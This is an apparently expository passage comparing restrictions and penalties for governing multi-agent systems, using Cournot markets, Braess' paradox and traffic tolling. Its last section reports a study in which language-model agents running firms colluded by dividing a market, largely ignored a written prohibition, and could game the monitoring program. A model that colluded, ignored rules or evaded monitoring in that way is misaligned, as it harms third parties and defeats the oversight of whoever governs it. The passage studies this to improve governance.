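Oesterle and Sharon prove that the algorithm finds the best restriction if ε is small enough and two assumptions hold. The first is that every restricted game has an equilibrium, which is not always true. For example, if two players of rock, paper, scissors also have a fourth action that always gives a higher reward than winning, both will choose it. If the governance forbids that action, no equilibrium remains unless the players randomise. The second assumption is that an *oracle*, a procedure the algorithm can call, returns the worst equilibrium of each restricted game. Finding equilibria is computationally hard in general, though Oesterle and Sharon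 give a method for games in which each reward is a quadratic function of the actions.

In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the length of the range divided by ε. With two players, an equilibrium uses at most two different actions, so each restriction leads to at most two new ones. For a range of length 108 and an ε of 0.1, the search is at most 1,080 steps deep, which gives a bound of 2¹⁰⁸⁰, or about 10³²⁵, restrictions.

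### What the search found

Oesterle and Sharon tested SOAR on the Cournot game. The best restriction forbids only outputs between 27 and 54, which make up 25% of the range. Each firm then produces 27 instead of 36, which raises total profit by 12.5% to 2,916.

The firms can still produce more than 54, but neither gains by doing so when the other produces 27. Producing 54 then earns a firm 54 · (108 − 27 − 54) = 1,458, the same as producing 27, and any higher output earns less. The governance therefore only needs to block the outputs that would earn a firm more than producing 27. A simple cap at 27 gives the same result but forbids 75% of the range.

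If the forbidden range ends at exactly 54, a firm is indifferent between producing 27 and 54 when the other produces 27. One firm producing 27 and the other 54 is therefore also an equilibrium, with a total profit of only 2,187. To rule this out, the forbidden range has to extend slightly beyond 54.

The predicted gain of 12.5% and degree of restriction of 25% don't depend on the size of the market. SOAR came close to both in markets whose range of outputs varied from 10 to 200. The number of times it called the oracle grew with the square of the range, far more slowly than the exponential bound. Oesterle and Sharon attribute this to discarding restrictions that cannot help. Another reason may be that many restrictions in this game differ only in where a single gap begins and ends, so different paths often lead to the same restriction.

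In a continuous version of Braess' paradox, two agents divided their traffic among several routes. SOAR again came close to the theoretical optimum, but with a much heavier restriction. For one choice of parameters, the paper's formulas show total reward rising from 32 to 34, or about 6%, but only if the governance forbids almost every way of using the middle route. A governance that values the agents' freedom might reasonably decide that the gain doesn't justify the restriction.

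### Estimating what agents will do

Oesterle says an advantage of restrictions is that the governance does not need to know the agents' rewards. This is true of enforcing a restriction, but SOAR needs the rewards to compute the equilibria it uses to choose a restriction. A governance that does not know the rewards has to learn from what the agents do.

Oesterle's earliest method does this by counting how often each agent has chosen each action in each state. In a simulated smart home, several agents can each change one thing per step, such as the window, the blinds or the heating. The governance is meant to prevent the window from being open while the heating is on. It multiplies the recorded frequencies to estimate the probability of every joint action, then adds up the probabilities of the joint actions that lead to an unwanted state. If the sum is above a threshold, it forbids the individual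 action that contributes most, and repeats this until the sum is low enough.

Oesterle ran simulations with two, three and five agents, whose behaviour he had fixed at random. Without governance, the home was in an unwanted state about 25% of the time. The governance reduced that share substantially in every case and forbade fewer actions as it learned, though it was less effective with more agents. The calculation also becomes slow as agents are added, because five agents with six actions each have 7,776 joint actions and ten have about 60 million.

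The probability of an unwanted state can exceed the threshold, which Oesterle describes as an upper bound, because an agent that cannot take one action takes another. Suppose an agent chooses two harmful actions 45% of the time each and a harmless one 10% of the time, and the threshold is 50%. The algorithm forbids one harmful action, then stops because the other contributes only 45%. If the agent keeps the same relative preferences, as Oesterle assumes, it now takes the other harmful action 45/55, or about 82%, of the time. The algorithm would have to rescale the probabilities after each removal for the bound to hold.

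### A governance that learns by trial and error

Oesterle and colleagues instead treated the governance as a reinforcement learning agent. Its environment is the whole multi-agent system, each of its actions is a set of actions the agents are allowed to take, and its reward is u. It learns which restrictions have led to good results, without estimating what each agent will do.

They tested this in a game that they call the dining diplomats' problem. Agents sit in a circle, and each plays a card in every round. An agent sees only its own card and those of its two neighbours. The governance sees all the cards and receives a reward of 1 if they all match, and 0 otherwise. Oesterle and colleagues compared three arrangements:

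- **No governance.** Each agent receives a reward when its card matches those of both neighbours.
- **Full control.** A governance sets restrictions, and the agents receive a reward only when all cards in the circle match.
- **Governed agents.** A governance sets restrictions, and each agent receives a reward when its card matches those of both neighbours.

The agents and the governance learned with PPO for 5 million steps, with ten runs per arrangement and size.

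| Agents | Cards | No governance | Full control | Governed agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Mostly coordinated | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| 10 | 5 | Struggled | Good | Similarly good |
| 15 | 7 | Never coordinated | About half as good as governed agents | Best of the three |
| 20 | 10 | Never coordinated | Never coordinated | Over 15–20% of rounds in four of ten runs |

In the largest game, the governance forbade about half of the cards. Its reward did not encourage it to leave the agents a choice, so Oesterle and colleagues conclude that it had learned to combine its own information about whether everybody matched with the agents' information about whether they matched their neighbours.

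This explanation is consistent with the odds. If 15 agents each pick one of seven cards at random, all 15 cards match about once in 680 billion rounds, so a learner that depends on this signal will probably never receive it. An agent and its two neighbours match about once in 49 rounds, which is often enough to learn from.

But the experiment is weak evidence that partial freedom is better than full control. The governance under "full control" could also allow several cards, and in the larger games it did. It differed from the governed arrangement only in what the agents were rewarded for, so the comparison measures the benefit of local rewards. Allowing only the first card in every state would achieve perfect coordination in a circle of any size, but PPO failed to learn this rule in the largest game. Full control therefore failed because the rule was hard to learn, and a designer who knew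 the game could have written it in advance.

Oesterle and colleagues also tried to make the governance more lenient by subtracting a penalty proportional to the degree of restriction. The governance then dropped almost all restrictions early in training. In many runs it explored so few restrictions afterwards that it never received a reward, even in the small games. The penalty had created an inaction trap, similar to the one penalties can create for agents.

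The agents also keep learning, so a restriction that works today may fail once they have adapted to it. This means the environment changes from the governance's point of view, and no known reinforcement learning algorithm is guaranteed to converge under these conditions. The governance therefore has to keep learning for as long as the system runs, unless the agents' policies are fixed, as they might be in certified self-driving cars.

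### Software for changing restrictions

Common software for multi-agent learning is designed for agents whose action sets stay the same. Oesterle, Grams and Bartelt therefore built DRAMA, an extension of PettingZoo, a widely used library of multi-agent environments. Before each agent acts, DRAMA gets the current restriction from a program called a *restrictor* and passes it on along with the agent's observation. The restrictor is an agent whose actions are restrictions, so a developer can write it by hand or train it with an ordinary learning algorithm.

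An agent trained by an ordinary algorithm may ignore the restriction and choose a forbidden action. DRAMA then stops with an error, unless the developer configures it to substitute a random allowed action or the nearest allowed one.

Oesterle and his co-authors trained a restrictor with DQN to open and close the five roads of a small Braess network. It learned to close the middle road, after which the drivers split about equally between the two remaining routes and their average travel time fell from about 17 to 15. Five roads allow only 32 combinations of open and closed roads, so a road authority could have tried each of them. The demonstration is useful mainly as a check that a standard learning algorithm can act as a restrictor without changes to the agents.

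Oesterle also suggests that language models could one day draft restrictions as written rules. An agent could still break such a rule unless a program checked each action against the rule and blocked any that violated it.

### What the governance needs

All these methods assume that the governance can enforce its restrictions. Oesterle and colleagues consider this realistic on digital platforms, where agents act by sending messages. The platform can reject a forbidden order. Elsewhere, only some agents may obey a restriction, and those that do can end up worse off than with no restriction, like the firm that kept to the cap while its rival ignored the fine.

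Finding a good restriction also requires knowing the governance's objective, since a restriction that is optimal for one objective can be harmful for another. In the Cournot game, u counts only the firms' profits. Customers gain the difference between what a unit is worth to them and what they pay. At a total output of Q, this gain adds up to Q²/2, so it falls from 2,592 to 1,458 when output falls from 72 to 54. The customers lose 1,134, while the firms gain 324. If u also included the customers' gain, the search would reject the restriction that it now selects.

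Giving all agents the same restriction works badly when they need to do different things. If one robot has to sort cans while another carries them, a ban on sorting stops both, and without a ban both may sort. Oesterle and Sharon acknowledge that uniform restrictions are unlikely to achieve the best outcome in such games. A rule that depends on what an agent observes can help, for example by allowing only the robot next to the table to sort. Both robots then follow the same rule but do different jobs, as long as they are in different places.

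### Recognising a bad restriction

To judge whether a restriction is well chosen, the governance has to compare its utility under the restriction with its utility when nothing is forbidden. It can use violations to detect a penalty that is too small, but not to judge the restriction itself, because if enforcement works, there are no violations under any restriction, good or bad.

Suppose the governance in the Cournot game forbids outputs between 27 and an upper limit that is too low. The table shows where the firms end up if they adjust one at a time.

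| Forbidden outputs | Output of each firm | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 and 36 | 2,592 |
| Between 27 and 40 | 40 and 40 | 2,240 |
| Between 27 and 50 | 27 and 50 | 2,387 |
| Between 27 and 55 | 27 and 27 | 2,916 |

Two of these restrictions are worse than no rule. When the upper limit is 40, each firm prefers to move up to 40 rather than down to 27, so the ban increases the overproduction it was meant to reduce. When the limit is 50, one firm produces 50 and earns 1,550, while the other produces 27 and earns 837. A governance that tried the limits in order and stopped at the first harmful one would never reach 55, so SOAR keeps unpromising restrictions in its queue.

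The timing of the comparison also matters. When the governance first forbids outputs between 27 and 50, both firms are producing 36 and must change their output. Against a rival that produces 36, an output of 27 earns 1,215 and an output of 50 earns 1,100, so both firms choose 27. For one round, total profit is 2,916, as high as under the best restriction. Then one firm notices that it would earn more by producing 50. Oesterle recommends that the governance observe a restriction's effects for enough steps before changing it, and for the same reason it should not trust an early success.

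Some bad restrictions show no effect at first. In the game where a ban on c lowers the worst outcome from 8 to 4, players who already choose a continue to do so, and the total stays at 8. The harm appears only if they start again from a different starting point. A governance that can simulate the agents should therefore run each restriction from many starting points and compare the lowest result with the outcome before the ban. If some runs settle at 8 and others at 4, the average would hide the runs that ended at 4.

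## Restrictions and penalties compared

An authority that closes a road has to know which road to close, while one that charges for the road has to know how drivers respond to the charge. Oesterle compares the two approaches in a traffic simulation, measuring how much each shortens trips and whether drivers with different valuations fare equally well.

### Tolls and closures in simulated traffic

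The simulated drivers cross a road network from a start to a destination, then begin again. With f drivers on a road, crossing it takes

l(f) = a + b(f/c)ᵈ,

where a is the time on an empty road, c is the road's capacity, and b and d determine how strongly congestion slows traffic. At each junction, a driver works out the best route from the current travel times and takes its first road.

Oesterle runs each network without governance, with some roads closed, and with tolls. Under tolls, a driver with valuation v minimises travel time plus v times the tolls on the route. The drivers have valuations of 0, 1, 2 or 5. The tolls follow a rule called Δ-tolling, which Sharon and colleagues introduced in 2017:

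new toll = R · d · (l(f) − l(0)) + (1 − R) · old toll

The term l(f) − l(0) is the delay due to congestion, and R, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the toll reacts. In steady traffic the toll settles at d · b(f/c)ᵈ. This equals f · l′(f), the extra delay that one more driver causes for the f drivers already on the road. Economists call such a toll a *marginal-cost toll*.

In one test on a random network with 59 junctions, the governance closed a single road. Over ten runs, closing the road and charging tolls each cut the average travel time by about 3%. To measure fairness, Oesterle fitted a straight line to travel time against valuation. The slope was −0.01 without governance, 0.0 with the closure and 0.74 with tolls. Under tolls, a driver with a valuation of 5 therefore took about 3.7 steps longer than one with a valuation of 0, on trips that averaged about 17 steps. On two other random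 networks, the slopes under tolls were 0.52 and 0.51.

The other test used a family of 21 networks built from increasing numbers of copies of Braess' paradox. Closures reduced travel time by a few percentage points more than tolls did. The slope stayed near zero with closures, but with tolls it changed direction as the networks grew, so that drivers with high valuations had longer trips on the smaller networks and drivers with low valuations had longer trips on the larger ones.

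Oesterle attributes this reversal to the structure of the network, but it could not occur in equilibrium. A driver with a valuation of 0 ignores tolls and takes the fastest route, so nobody with the same start and destination can be faster. But the simulated drivers choose routes using current travel times, and traffic can build up ahead of them before they get there. The reversal may therefore come from how these drivers choose routes rather than from the tolls.

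### Why tolls miss the road that should be closed

A marginal-cost toll depends on congestion, so a road whose travel time never changes has a toll of zero. In Braess' paradox, the road that should be closed is of this kind, so these tolls can keep drivers off it only by making the roads that lead to and from it expensive.

Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, give an example in which drivers choose between two routes. Each route has one road that always takes 1 unit of time and one congestible road, where the travel time equals the fraction of drivers using it. A link that takes no time lets drivers use both congestible roads and avoid the other two. Every driver does so, and the trip takes 2 units. If an authority closes the link, half of the drivers take each route and the trip takes 1.5 units.

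Marginal-cost tolls settle at 0.5 on each congestible road and 0 on the link. A driver who used the link would have a travel time of 1 and pay a toll of 1, while the others have a travel time of 1.5 and pay 0.5. Both totals are 2, so nobody gains by using the link. But this holds only for drivers with a valuation of 1. Drivers with a lower valuation prefer the link because the time it saves matters more to them than the extra toll.

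Suppose half of the drivers have a price sensitivity of 0 and the other half a price sensitivity of 2. The first group keeps using the link despite the toll, which puts 75% of the traffic on each congestible road. Their trips take 1.5 and the other drivers' trips take 1.75, for an average of 1.625. This is worse than the 1.5 everyone would get if the link were closed, and the drivers who don't mind paying have the shorter trips. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) also finds that, on parallel roads, what tolls can guarantee depends on the ratio between the lowest and highest price sensitivity.

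A toll on the link itself would work better. If all drivers have a valuation of 1, a toll of 0.5 on the link is enough to keep them off it, and nobody pays. Oesterle's experiment tests only one toll rule, which cannot charge for the link that causes the problem. The experiment also includes drivers with a valuation of 0, whom no toll can influence.

### Knowing which roads to close

The experiment gives closures an advantage because the helpful ones were known in advance. Oesterle knew the best closures for the Braess networks from the way he built them, and he found the random network by searching for one in which closing a single road reduces travel time. He did not select the random network for fairness or for how tolls would perform, so the comparison is not rigged against tolls. But the result shows only that a closure can match tolls where a good closure exists.

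The best roads to close are hard to find on an arbitrary network. Oesterle cites a proof by Roughgarden that, in a network with n junctions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor smaller than n/2 of the best closures unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Δ-tolling needs only each road's current travel time, its travel time when empty, and the exponent d.

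The best closure can also change with demand. Oesterle describes a network in which two Braess paradoxes overlap. The table shows how the travel time, when all drivers make the same trip, depends on which of two roads (here called X and Y) the governance closes.

| Closed roads | All drivers go from 0 to 3 | All drivers go from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 25 |
| X | 15 | 26 |
| Y | 17 | 25 |
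| X and Y | 18 | 24 |

Closing only X helps traffic from 0 to 3 but slows traffic from A to B, while closing both roads has the opposite effect. A governance that uses closures has to detect when demand changes and identify which closure suits the new pattern.

### What happens to the revenue

When Oesterle adds the tolls to the drivers' travel time, tolling performs much worse on the Braess networks. He counts this as another argument for restrictions, which involve no payments. But the payments are a loss to the drivers only if the governance keeps the money or spends it on something that doesn't benefit them.

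The Cournot game makes this easy to calculate. With a cap of 27 units, each firm earns 1,458, compared with 1,296 without a rule. Suppose the governance instead charges a tax of t on every unit. A firm then earns

q₁ · (108 − t − q₁ − q₂),

and in equilibrium each firm produces (108 − t)/3. A tax of 27 therefore leads both firms to produce 27, just as the cap does. Each firm earns 27 · 54 = 1,458 before tax and pays 27 · 27 = 729. If the governance keeps the revenue, each firm is left with 729, far less than without any rule. If it returns 729 to each firm, both have 1,458, as under the cap.

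Each firm's refund must not depend on its own output. If the governance divided the revenue equally, each firm would get back half of its own tax. A tax of 27 would then have the same effect as one of 13.5, and each firm would produce 31.5. To get the intended effect, the governance would have to double the tax to 54. On a road with thousands of drivers, one driver's toll hardly changes the refund, so the problem is negligible.

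The cap and the tax also have different effects when the firms value money differently. If one firm has a valuation of 1 and the other 0.1, a tax of 27 leads them to produce 18.9 and 43.2 respectively. Total output is 62.1 instead of 54, and the first firm's market share falls from half to about 30% because it minds the tax more. An enforced cap would still hold both firms at 27.

Returning the toll revenue to drivers in the Braess example changes which method looks better for them. Each driver's total cost is travel time plus tolls, with the tolls converted to time using that driver's valuation. With an equal refund, every driver gets back 1.125, the average toll payment.

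| | Drivers with v = 0 | Drivers with v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 2 |
| Link closed | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tolls, travel time only | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Tolls, revenue kept | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| Tolls, revenue returned equally | 1.5 | 1 |

If the governance keeps the money, the drivers with a valuation of 2 are worse off than with no rule. With an equal refund, they receive 0.375 more than they pay, which more than makes up for their longer trip. They then do better than under the closure, and the other drivers do equally well. A comparison of travel times alone would still make the tolls look unfair to the drivers with a valuation of 2.

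### When taxes beat closing roads

Cole and colleagues study the case where the governance cannot return the revenue. This can happen because refunds are impractical or because the "tax" is something that can't be refunded, such as a delay. They define cost as travel time plus taxes, and assume that all drivers have the same origin, destination and valuation.

In this model, closing roads is the same as setting taxes that can only be 0 or +∞. This is Oesterle's description of a restriction with the sign reversed, since a tax is a cost and not a reward. A large enough tax can always replace a closure, so the best taxes are never worse than the best closures. Whether they are better depends on how travel time grows with traffic:

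- **Linear growth.** If the travel time on every road is a linear function of its traffic, no taxes achieve a lower cost than the best closures, on any network. Marginal-cost tolls never reduce the cost at all. In the Braess example, it stays at 2.
- **Nonlinear growth.** On some networks, taxes achieve a far lower cost than any set of closures.
- **Largest possible benefit.** With linear growth, neither taxes nor closures can reduce the cost by more than a factor of 4/3, which closing the link in the Braess example achieves. With arbitrary growth, the largest factor is n/2, rounded down, for a network with n junctions. This too is the same for both methods.

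The results for nonlinear growth are compatible because the limit of n/2 concerns only the network on which each method helps most. On another network, closures may do little while taxes help a great deal.

Even with linear growth, no efficient algorithm for setting taxes can guarantee a cost within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the lowest possible, unless P = NP. Taxes never reduce the cost by more than a factor of 4/3 on such networks, so charging nothing already gives the best guarantee an efficient algorithm can offer.

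If the governance returns the revenue, only travel time counts. With equal valuations, marginal-cost tolls then achieve the lowest possible total travel time, which closures can at best match. In the earlier example with a short, congestible road and a long road that always takes 1, closing either road leaves the average time at 1, while a toll of 0.5 on the short road reduces it to 0.75.

A restriction can also close a road only partly. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) generalises closures by reducing a road's capacity to a threshold. If the governance admits only half of the drivers to the short road, the average time is also 0.75, but the governance then has to decide which drivers to admit.

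### Choosing who may act

A penalty can determine which agents act without the governance knowing anything about individual agents. Suppose an action harms others by 50 and is worth 10 to one agent and 100 to another. Without a rule, both agents act, and the total benefit minus harm is 110 − 100 = 10. If the governance forbids the action, the total is 0. With a penalty of 50, only the second agent acts, and the total is 100 − 50 = 50. The governance has to know the harm but not what the action is worth to each agent. To get the same result from individual restrictions, it would have to know which agent to exempt, and both would have a reason to claim to need the exemption.

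The charge works only if the agents value money similarly. If the second agent has a valuation of 5, the charge costs it the equivalent of 250, so it doesn't act. If the first has a valuation of 0.1, the charge costs it the equivalent of only 5, so it acts. The total is then 10 − 50 = −40, and a ban would have been better.

Weitzman (1974), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, compares prices and rationing as ways to get a scarce good to those who need it most. Prices do better when needs differ widely or incomes are similar, while rationing does better when needs are similar or incomes are unequal. In a multi-agent system, the equivalent of unequal incomes is a wide spread of valuations, which a governance should expect when different owners have built the agents.

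The argument for prices also concerns actions that should sometimes happen, since a price is meant to separate the cases where the gain exceeds the harm from those where it doesn't. If the harm in the example were 150, it would exceed either agent's gain, and nobody should act. A charge of 150 could at best work as well as the ban, and an agent that placed a low enough value on the charge would ignore it.

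For actions that should be rare, the governance can combine both methods by issuing a fixed number of permits, which limits how often the action occurs, and letting agents trade them, which determines who takes it. With one permit in the original example, the first agent would sell it to the second for between 10 and 100, if both value money equally. However, according to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, fixed amounts can be more efficient than tradable ones if the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. For instance, a permit to emit one pollutant shouldn't necessarily be exchangeable for a permit to emit another.

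### Uncertainty about the agents' gains

When an action comes in degrees, such as driving at a certain speed, the governance can penalise it or limit it. If the governance knew exactly how much the agents gained from the action, both methods could achieve the same result. Weitzman (1974) worked out which method does better when the governance doesn't know this.

Suppose a delivery robot gains (10 + θ)a − a²/2 from driving at speed a, where θ is −2 or 2 with equal probability. A regulator must choose a rule before learning θ. Consider first the case where each unit of speed harms others by 4. If the regulator charges the robot 4 per unit of speed, it drives at 4 or 8, depending on θ. Both speeds are ideal because the charge equals the harm. The best fixed limit is 6, which is too strict when θ is 2 and too lenient when θ is −2. In either case, the gain minus the harm is 2 lower than at the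 ideal speed.

Now suppose that speeds up to 4 are harmless and that the harm above this is (a − 4)². The ideal speed is then about 5.3 or 6.7, again depending on θ. The limit of 6 is close to both, whereas with a penalty of 4 the robot still drives at 4 or 8.

| Harm to others | Average loss with a charge of 4 | Average loss with a limit of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 per unit of speed | 0 | 2 |
| (a − 4)² above a speed of 4 | 2.67 | 0.67 |

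The result depends on two slopes. Let c be the rate at which the robot's gain from an extra unit of speed falls as it drives faster, b the rate at which the harm from an extra unit rises, and σ² the variance of θ. The advantage of the charge over the limit is

σ²(c − b) / (2c²).

A charge is better than a limit if b is smaller than c, and worse if b is larger. Here c is 1, while b is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) shows that the same rule applies when several jurisdictions affect each other and each chooses its own method, provided their uncertainties are independent.

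Many prohibited actions become much more harmful past a certain point, as when a robot moves too fast to stop in time. A limit is then better than a penalty, because a small error in setting the penalty could lead the robot past that point. If the harm grows evenly, as with energy use at a constant price, a penalty lets each robot adjust to its own circumstances.

### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

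Oesterle distinguishes between treating agents alike and giving them equally good outcomes. A closed road and a uniform toll both treat drivers alike, since everyone faces the same closure or price. In his experiment, the two measures lead to different outcomes because drivers with different valuations respond differently to the toll.

Oesterle's measure of fairness covers only differences linked to valuation. In the network with two overlapping paradoxes, closing both roads can shorten trips from A to B while lengthening trips from 0 to 3. If valuations are spread evenly across both groups, the slope stays at zero, although one group has gained at the other's expense. An average can hide even larger differences. In Oesterle's example, the total waiting time at a junction is the same whether a hundred cars each wait five seconds or one car waits 500 seconds and the rest drive straight through.

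A low valuation also has several possible explanations, as does a high one. A driver who would pay a lot to save a minute may be rich or may be on the way to hospital. Many people would call it unfair if tolls gave faster trips to the rich, but tolls should give faster trips to people in a hurry. The slope of 0.74 cannot distinguish between these cases because the simulation gives each driver a valuation without a reason for it.

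The governance can also allocate access at random. Oesterle suggests opening a motorway entrance to each car with a probability of 30%. All drivers then have the same chance, whatever their wealth, but a driver on the way to hospital gets no priority. He also suggests restricting a resource and letting drivers respond. In a simulated district with two car parks of ten spaces each, too many drivers headed for the more convenient one and congested the road to it. Closing four of its spaces made it less attractive and gave the highest average utility. Drivers could still choose either car park, and nobody had to pay.

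### Sanctions on language-model agents

Simulated drivers obey closures and respond to tolls by a fixed formula. An agent based on a language model can also read a rule, and it may follow it even without a sanction, or ignore it. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether a written prohibition is enough on its own in a Cournot market with two firms and two products.

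A language model ran each firm and had to maximise its long-run profit. In every round it saw up to 30 earlier rounds and its own notes, then decided how much of each product to make. The firms could not talk to each other. Earlier work by Lin and colleagues had found that such agents tend to divide the market, so that each firm dominates one product. The experiment compared three conditions:

- **No governance.** The agents received only the market information and their goal.
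- **Written prohibition.** The prompt also forbade collusion, dividing the market and holding back output, and warned that the firms might be monitored.
- **Enforced sanctions.** A program checked each round for signs of market division. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort it could suspend a firm from the market. Firms could regain good standing after two rounds without signs of collusion.

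Under enforced sanctions, each firm's prompt included its status, its penalties, the changes it should make and its rival's standing. The program did not alter the quantities the agents chose, except that a suspended firm had to produce nothing.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired each of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself and with the other two. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times per condition, which gave 90 runs per condition. They rated collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market was, relative to the Cournot equilibrium.

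| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs rated 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs rated 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written prohibition made little difference on average, but its effect varied between models. The rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. Enforced sanctions lowered the rating in all six pairings. This consistency is better evidence than the very small p-values for the individual runs, because runs with the same models are not fully independent.

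The sanctions still fell far short of a ban. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. It suspended firms only 12 times and rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. In one run, a firm fined at the 100% rate had not completed a clean round by round 25. A 100% fine takes the whole profit whatever the firm produces, so apart from the minimum fine, the firm's only reason to change is the chance to recover its standing.

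The experiment does not show how much of the effect came from the fines. The agents under sanctions also received feedback in every round, including advice to diversify, while the written prohibition never changed. A condition with the same feedback but no fines would separate the two. The program also checked for specialisation and concentration, the measures the collusion rating is based on. An agent could improve its rating by making some of each product while holding back total output. Total profit did fall, from about 79,800 without governance to 66,800, but the fines themselves may account for part of the drop.

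Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the sanctions in pilot runs and fixed them before collecting the reported results, which makes it less likely that the sanctions were tuned to chance results. But the results cover only three small models from 2025 in one kind of market. More capable agents might follow a written rule more reliably, or find ways to collude that the program doesn't detect.

No condition in this experiment prevented the firms from dividing the market, for example by limiting the share of output a firm could devote to one product. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (Dong, 2025) does set hard limits on what language-model agents can decide together, in a simulated reinsurance business. Dong reports more stable prices and better compliance than with fixed automation or a single language model. But the system also gave the agents specialised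 roles and structured messages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limits. Neither experiment compares a restriction with a penalty for the same forbidden action.

### What each method needs

The table assumes that the governance wants to influence agents it did not build.

| Method | What the governance must know | What it must control | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same restriction for all agents | Which actions to forbid, and how agents will respond | Access to the forbidden actions | The governance pays for enforcement; agents lose what the actions were worth to them |
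| Fixed penalty for each violation | The highest deterrence threshold, and who broke the rule | Detection and collection | Violators, and compliant agents flagged by mistake |
| Charge equal to the harm | The harm from each action, and whether agents value money similarly | Measurement and collection | Agents that act, unless the governance returns the revenue |
| Tradable permits | How much of the action to allow | Access without a permit, and the trade in permits | Agents that buy permits pay those that sell them |
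| Written prohibition without sanctions | Which actions to forbid, and whether agents follow instructions | The text that the agents read | Those harmed when agents ignore the rule |
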